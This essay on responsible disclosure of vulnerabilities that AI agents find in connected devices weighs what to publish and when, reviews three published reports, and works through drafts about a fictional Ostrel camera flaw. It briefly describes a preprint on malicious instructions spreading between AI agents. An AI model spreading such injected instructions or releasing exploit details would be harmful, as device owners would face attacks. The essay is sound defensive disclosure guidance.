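| Detail | What an honest reader gains | What an attacker gains | When to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, such as "watches live video" | The main evidence of severity | Knowledge that such a flaw exists somewhere | At once |
| Flaw class, such as "missing login check" | A rough idea of the skill involved | Something to test for in similar products | At once if the class is broad and the product is unnamed; otherwise after a fix |
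| Product | Owners can act, and others can check the claim | A target to buy and study | After a fix; sooner if attacks have begun or no fix is coming |
| Version | Owners can tell whether they have the flaw | Which firmware versions to compare | After a fix, in the same notice |
| Component, such as "the pairing feature" | Owners can switch it off, and other makers can check shared code | Where to look | After a fix, once owners have had time to install it; sooner if switching it off is the best protection |
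| Transcript of the run | The best evidence of what the agent did and how much help it had | Usually the whole attack | Never in full; a summary at once |
| Proof of concept | A way to reproduce the result | A working attack, or most of one | Never, if many owners must update by hand |

The entry for the proof of concept is the most debatable. Tay and colleagues could identify 290 models with unannounced flaws only because other researchers had published exploits. If finders had kept all of those exploits private, owners of those models would be less likely to learn about the flaws. An evaluator can recover some of this benefit by giving the proof of concept to the maker, a coordinator and a few trusted researchers, and asking them to test related models. Fewer people will look, and the evaluator has to decide whom to trust. For a device that thousands of people will never update, this is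 probably still better than publishing a working attack.

A summary written from scratch is safer to publish than an edited transcript, though less informative. An agent may write thousands of lines in one run and mention the vulnerable feature in dozens of places, and an editor who misses even one mention could reveal the flaw. The evaluator can show the full transcript to an outside reviewer, who can then publicly confirm that the summary is fair.

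Details that are harmless on their own can also identify a product when a reader combines them. Suppose 400 models of home camera are on sale. One in ten runs on a battery, one in eight of those stores video on a card, and one in five of those comes with a separate base station. An evaluator that mentions all three features narrows the list from 400 models to 40, then five, then one. Before the evaluator publishes the report, someone who did not work on the test should try to identify the product from the draft with an ordinary web search.

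### How three published reports hid their subjects

NCC Group wrote two versions of its study, and DSIT privately received the fuller one. The public version names no makers or products and labels each device by type and price level, such as a "low end" camera. It keeps the title and risk rating of every issue, so readers can see that office phones did much worse than cameras, and that the expensive phone had more serious flaws than the cheap one.

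The public version says it leaves out descriptions of the issues, but its summaries still explain several of them in a sentence or two. They also give the age of the outdated software inside some devices. Someone who collected firmware from the likely products could try to identify the devices by matching those ages. The ages also add little beyond the fact that the software was years old.

Readers of the public version also can't resolve its mistakes. The passage on the high-end storage device begins with a finding about the low-end one, a default password, apparently because someone copied the text across. The high-end device's own list of issues doesn't include the password, so it probably affected only the low-end device, but outsiders can't check.

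*Home Router Security Report 2022* (vom Dorp and Helmke, 2022), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, compares the firmware of 122 routers from seven makers. It replaces the makers' names with the letters A to G, in shuffled order. Every maker saw the results before publication and could respond, and an appendix covers those discussions.

The letters may be easy to decode. The charts show the number of routers beside each letter, and all seven numbers are different. Vom Dorp and Helmke also published information about the firmware they tested. If it shows which maker each router came from, a reader can match the letters to the makers by counting each maker's routers. Vom Dorp and Helmke's analysis tool is also public, and they invite readers to reproduce the results with it.

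The risk to owners is small because the study measured things like the age of updates and did not publish attacks. However, it shows that an evaluator may have to choose between anonymity and letting others repeat the work. Repeatability seems more valuable here. Five makers had updated at least half of their routers within the previous 127 days, while at the other two the typical router had gone more than 500 days without an update. Shoppers could have used the names, and attackers could already look up release dates on the makers' websites.

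*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026), a preprint on malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, is a more cautious example. Zha and Wang state in their ethics statement and disclosure note that they notified the maintainers of every affected product before publication. They name the class of flaw and publish their search method, combined results and a defence. They withhold the products' names and versions, the vulnerable locations, the malicious text and the attack scripts. They also state that they tested only their own agents and accounts.

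This is close to what a device evaluator should do, and developers of other products can use the defence immediately. The search method is the riskiest part to publish, because an attacker could try it on likely products. Zha and Wang promise further details once protections exist or an agreed date arrives, but they don't say what happens if a maintainer neither fixes the flaw nor agrees to a date. A deadline like CERT/CC's would cover that case.

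### Should owners know which product has the flaw?

The best objection to withholding a product's name is that its owners won't know to unplug it, replace it or watch for a patch. The evaluator has in effect decided for them that they will keep using it. The objection gets stronger the longer the evaluator withholds the name.

Naming the product before a fix reduces the number of victims only if enough owners disconnect it to offset the added risk to the rest. As a rough calculation, suppose 5% of owners would disconnect the device after a warning. Naming it protects them but makes attacks on the other 95% more likely, so the total falls only if the risk to each remaining owner rises by less than about 5% (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05). That is unlikely if attackers did not already know about the flaw. If half of the owners would disconnect the device, the total would fall as long as the risk to the others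 less than doubled.

The evaluator should name the product if attackers are already using the flaw, because they learn little from the name. The evaluator should also name it if the maker will never release a fix, because someone will probably find the flaw during the years the device stays in use. In that case, the report should tell owners to replace or isolate the device, while still withholding the component and the proof of concept. The case for naming is also stronger when owners can protect themselves with a simple step, such as turning off remote access, since more of them will do that than throw away a working device.

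Someone with a camera in a child's bedroom may reasonably feel entitled to know about a flaw in it, even if the warning raises the total risk to other owners. Counting victims doesn't account for that claim. The evaluator can't tell that person which device is flawed without telling everyone, so a short delay in naming it seems defensible, but only if the evaluator announces when the delay will end.

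In the meantime, the evaluator can give advice that applies to every product of the type. NCC Group tells businesses to keep connected devices on a separate part of the network, switch off features they don't need and install updates regularly. A careful owner can follow this advice without knowing which devices failed. Most people probably won't, because a general warning about cameras is much easier to ignore than one about their own camera.

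NCC Group finished testing in March 2023. The public version of its report, dated November 2024, calls both office phones "extremely insecure" but still names no products. If the makers heard about the flaws promptly, they had 20 months to fix them, far longer than any standard deadline. By then, naming the fixed products, and any that would never get a fix, would have helped buyers more than attackers.

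### One camera, three drafts

Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the Wren 2, a home camera from an invented maker called Ostrel. Anyone on the same network can watch live video without the password. The evaluator reports the flaw on 4 January 2027 and wants to publish its result before Ostrel has a fix. Its first draft reads:

> Our agent watched live video from the Ostrel Wren 2 without a password in three of ten runs. The flaw is in the feature that connects the camera to a new phone, and it affects firmware 4.1. We have attached a video of the attack. Ostrel is working on a fix.

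This draft reveals too much, because an attacker can buy a Wren 2, go straight to the feature and start testing. The video may also help attackers, as the PHP Foundation says Calif's did, even if it shows no code. Yet honest readers learn little about the agent, because the draft leaves out what access it started with, how much help it had and how long it took.

Somebody objects, and the evaluator overcorrects:

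> Our agent autonomously compromised a popular smart-home device using a novel, high-severity vulnerability. We are withholding all details in line with responsible disclosure.

This is safe but nearly useless. The device could be a door lock or a light bulb. "Compromised" could mean anything from reading its name to taking full control, and "autonomously" could cover any amount of preparation. Readers can't tell whether the agent succeeded every time or once in a thousand runs. The flaw is also medium severity, not high, because it affects only confidentiality and the attacker has to be on the same network. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the exploitability is 2.84, which gives a score of 6.5.

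The third draft is adequate:

> In December 2026, our agent watched live video from a current home camera without the password. It succeeded in three of ten runs (95% interval: 11% to 60%). The flaw is a missing login check. An attacker has to be on the same network as the camera, but the owner doesn't have to do anything. We rate the flaw 6.5 (medium) under CVSS 3.1 (AV:A/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N). The agent started on that network with the maker's public firmware and standard analysis tools, but no source code or password. One of our engineers spent two days setting up the test and restarted the camera between runs, but nobody gave the agent technical hints. Each run had a limit of eight hours, and the ten runs cost $600. One specialist with the same materials, who did not know whether the camera had a flaw, took 22 hours to find it. We repeated the attack on a second camera with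 the latest firmware, and a paid outside tester also reproduced it. We told the maker on 4 January 2027, and it has confirmed the flaw. We will name the camera when a fix is available, or on 18 February if there is none. Until then, owners of any home camera should keep it off networks they share with visitors, and install updates.

Readers can now judge the result knowing that the agent had useful materials but no hints, that it failed more often than it succeeded, and that a specialist could do the same thing in about three working days. They can also see the weak points, such as the reliance on one specialist and a small number of runs. An attacker learns that some home camera lacks a login check, which anyone attacking cameras would test for anyway.

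The wording matters more than the score here. A reader who sees only the 6.5, or "Medium", would underestimate a flaw that lets a house guest, or anyone who controls another device in the home, watch the living room. But the phrase "watches live video" on its own might lead a reader to assume that a stranger can do it from another country.

The evaluator has left out that the camera has a battery and a base station, and that Ostrel has paid researchers for reports of flaws since 2023. Mentioning the payments would help to show that the camera had faced earlier scrutiny, but it could identify Ostrel, because perhaps few camera makers have such a programme. The draft could also include a commitment to the full report.

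Ostrel releases a fix on 9 February, and the evaluator adds an update:

> The camera is the Ostrel Wren 2. Version 4.2, released on 9 February 2027, fixes the flaw. The camera doesn't update itself, so owners need to install this version through the app. The older Wren 1 has the same flaw and will not get a fix, because Ostrel has ended support for it. Owners of the Wren 1 should stop using it on any network that other people can join. Ostrel compared the code of its other cameras and says none is affected, but we have not checked this. Ostrel also found that an intruder could change some of the camera's settings, so we have raised our rating from 6.5 (medium) to 7.1 (high). The agent's results have not changed. We will not publish the exploit or say which feature has the flaw.

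Only one answer changed: damage to integrity went from none to low. This raises the impact score from 3.60 to 4.22 and moves the flaw from medium to high severity. The evaluator should explain such a change, because otherwise readers may suspect that the evaluator exaggerated or played down the first result.

If the Wren 2 were the only camera with the flaw, the evaluator could reasonably name the affected feature a month or so after the fix. That is harder to justify because the Wren 1 also has the flaw and won't be updated. A skilled attacker may find the feature anyway by comparing Ostrel's old and new firmware, but naming it would help less skilled attackers target the Wren 1 cameras still in people's homes. The report still needs to name the Wren 1 so that its owners don't wait for a fix.
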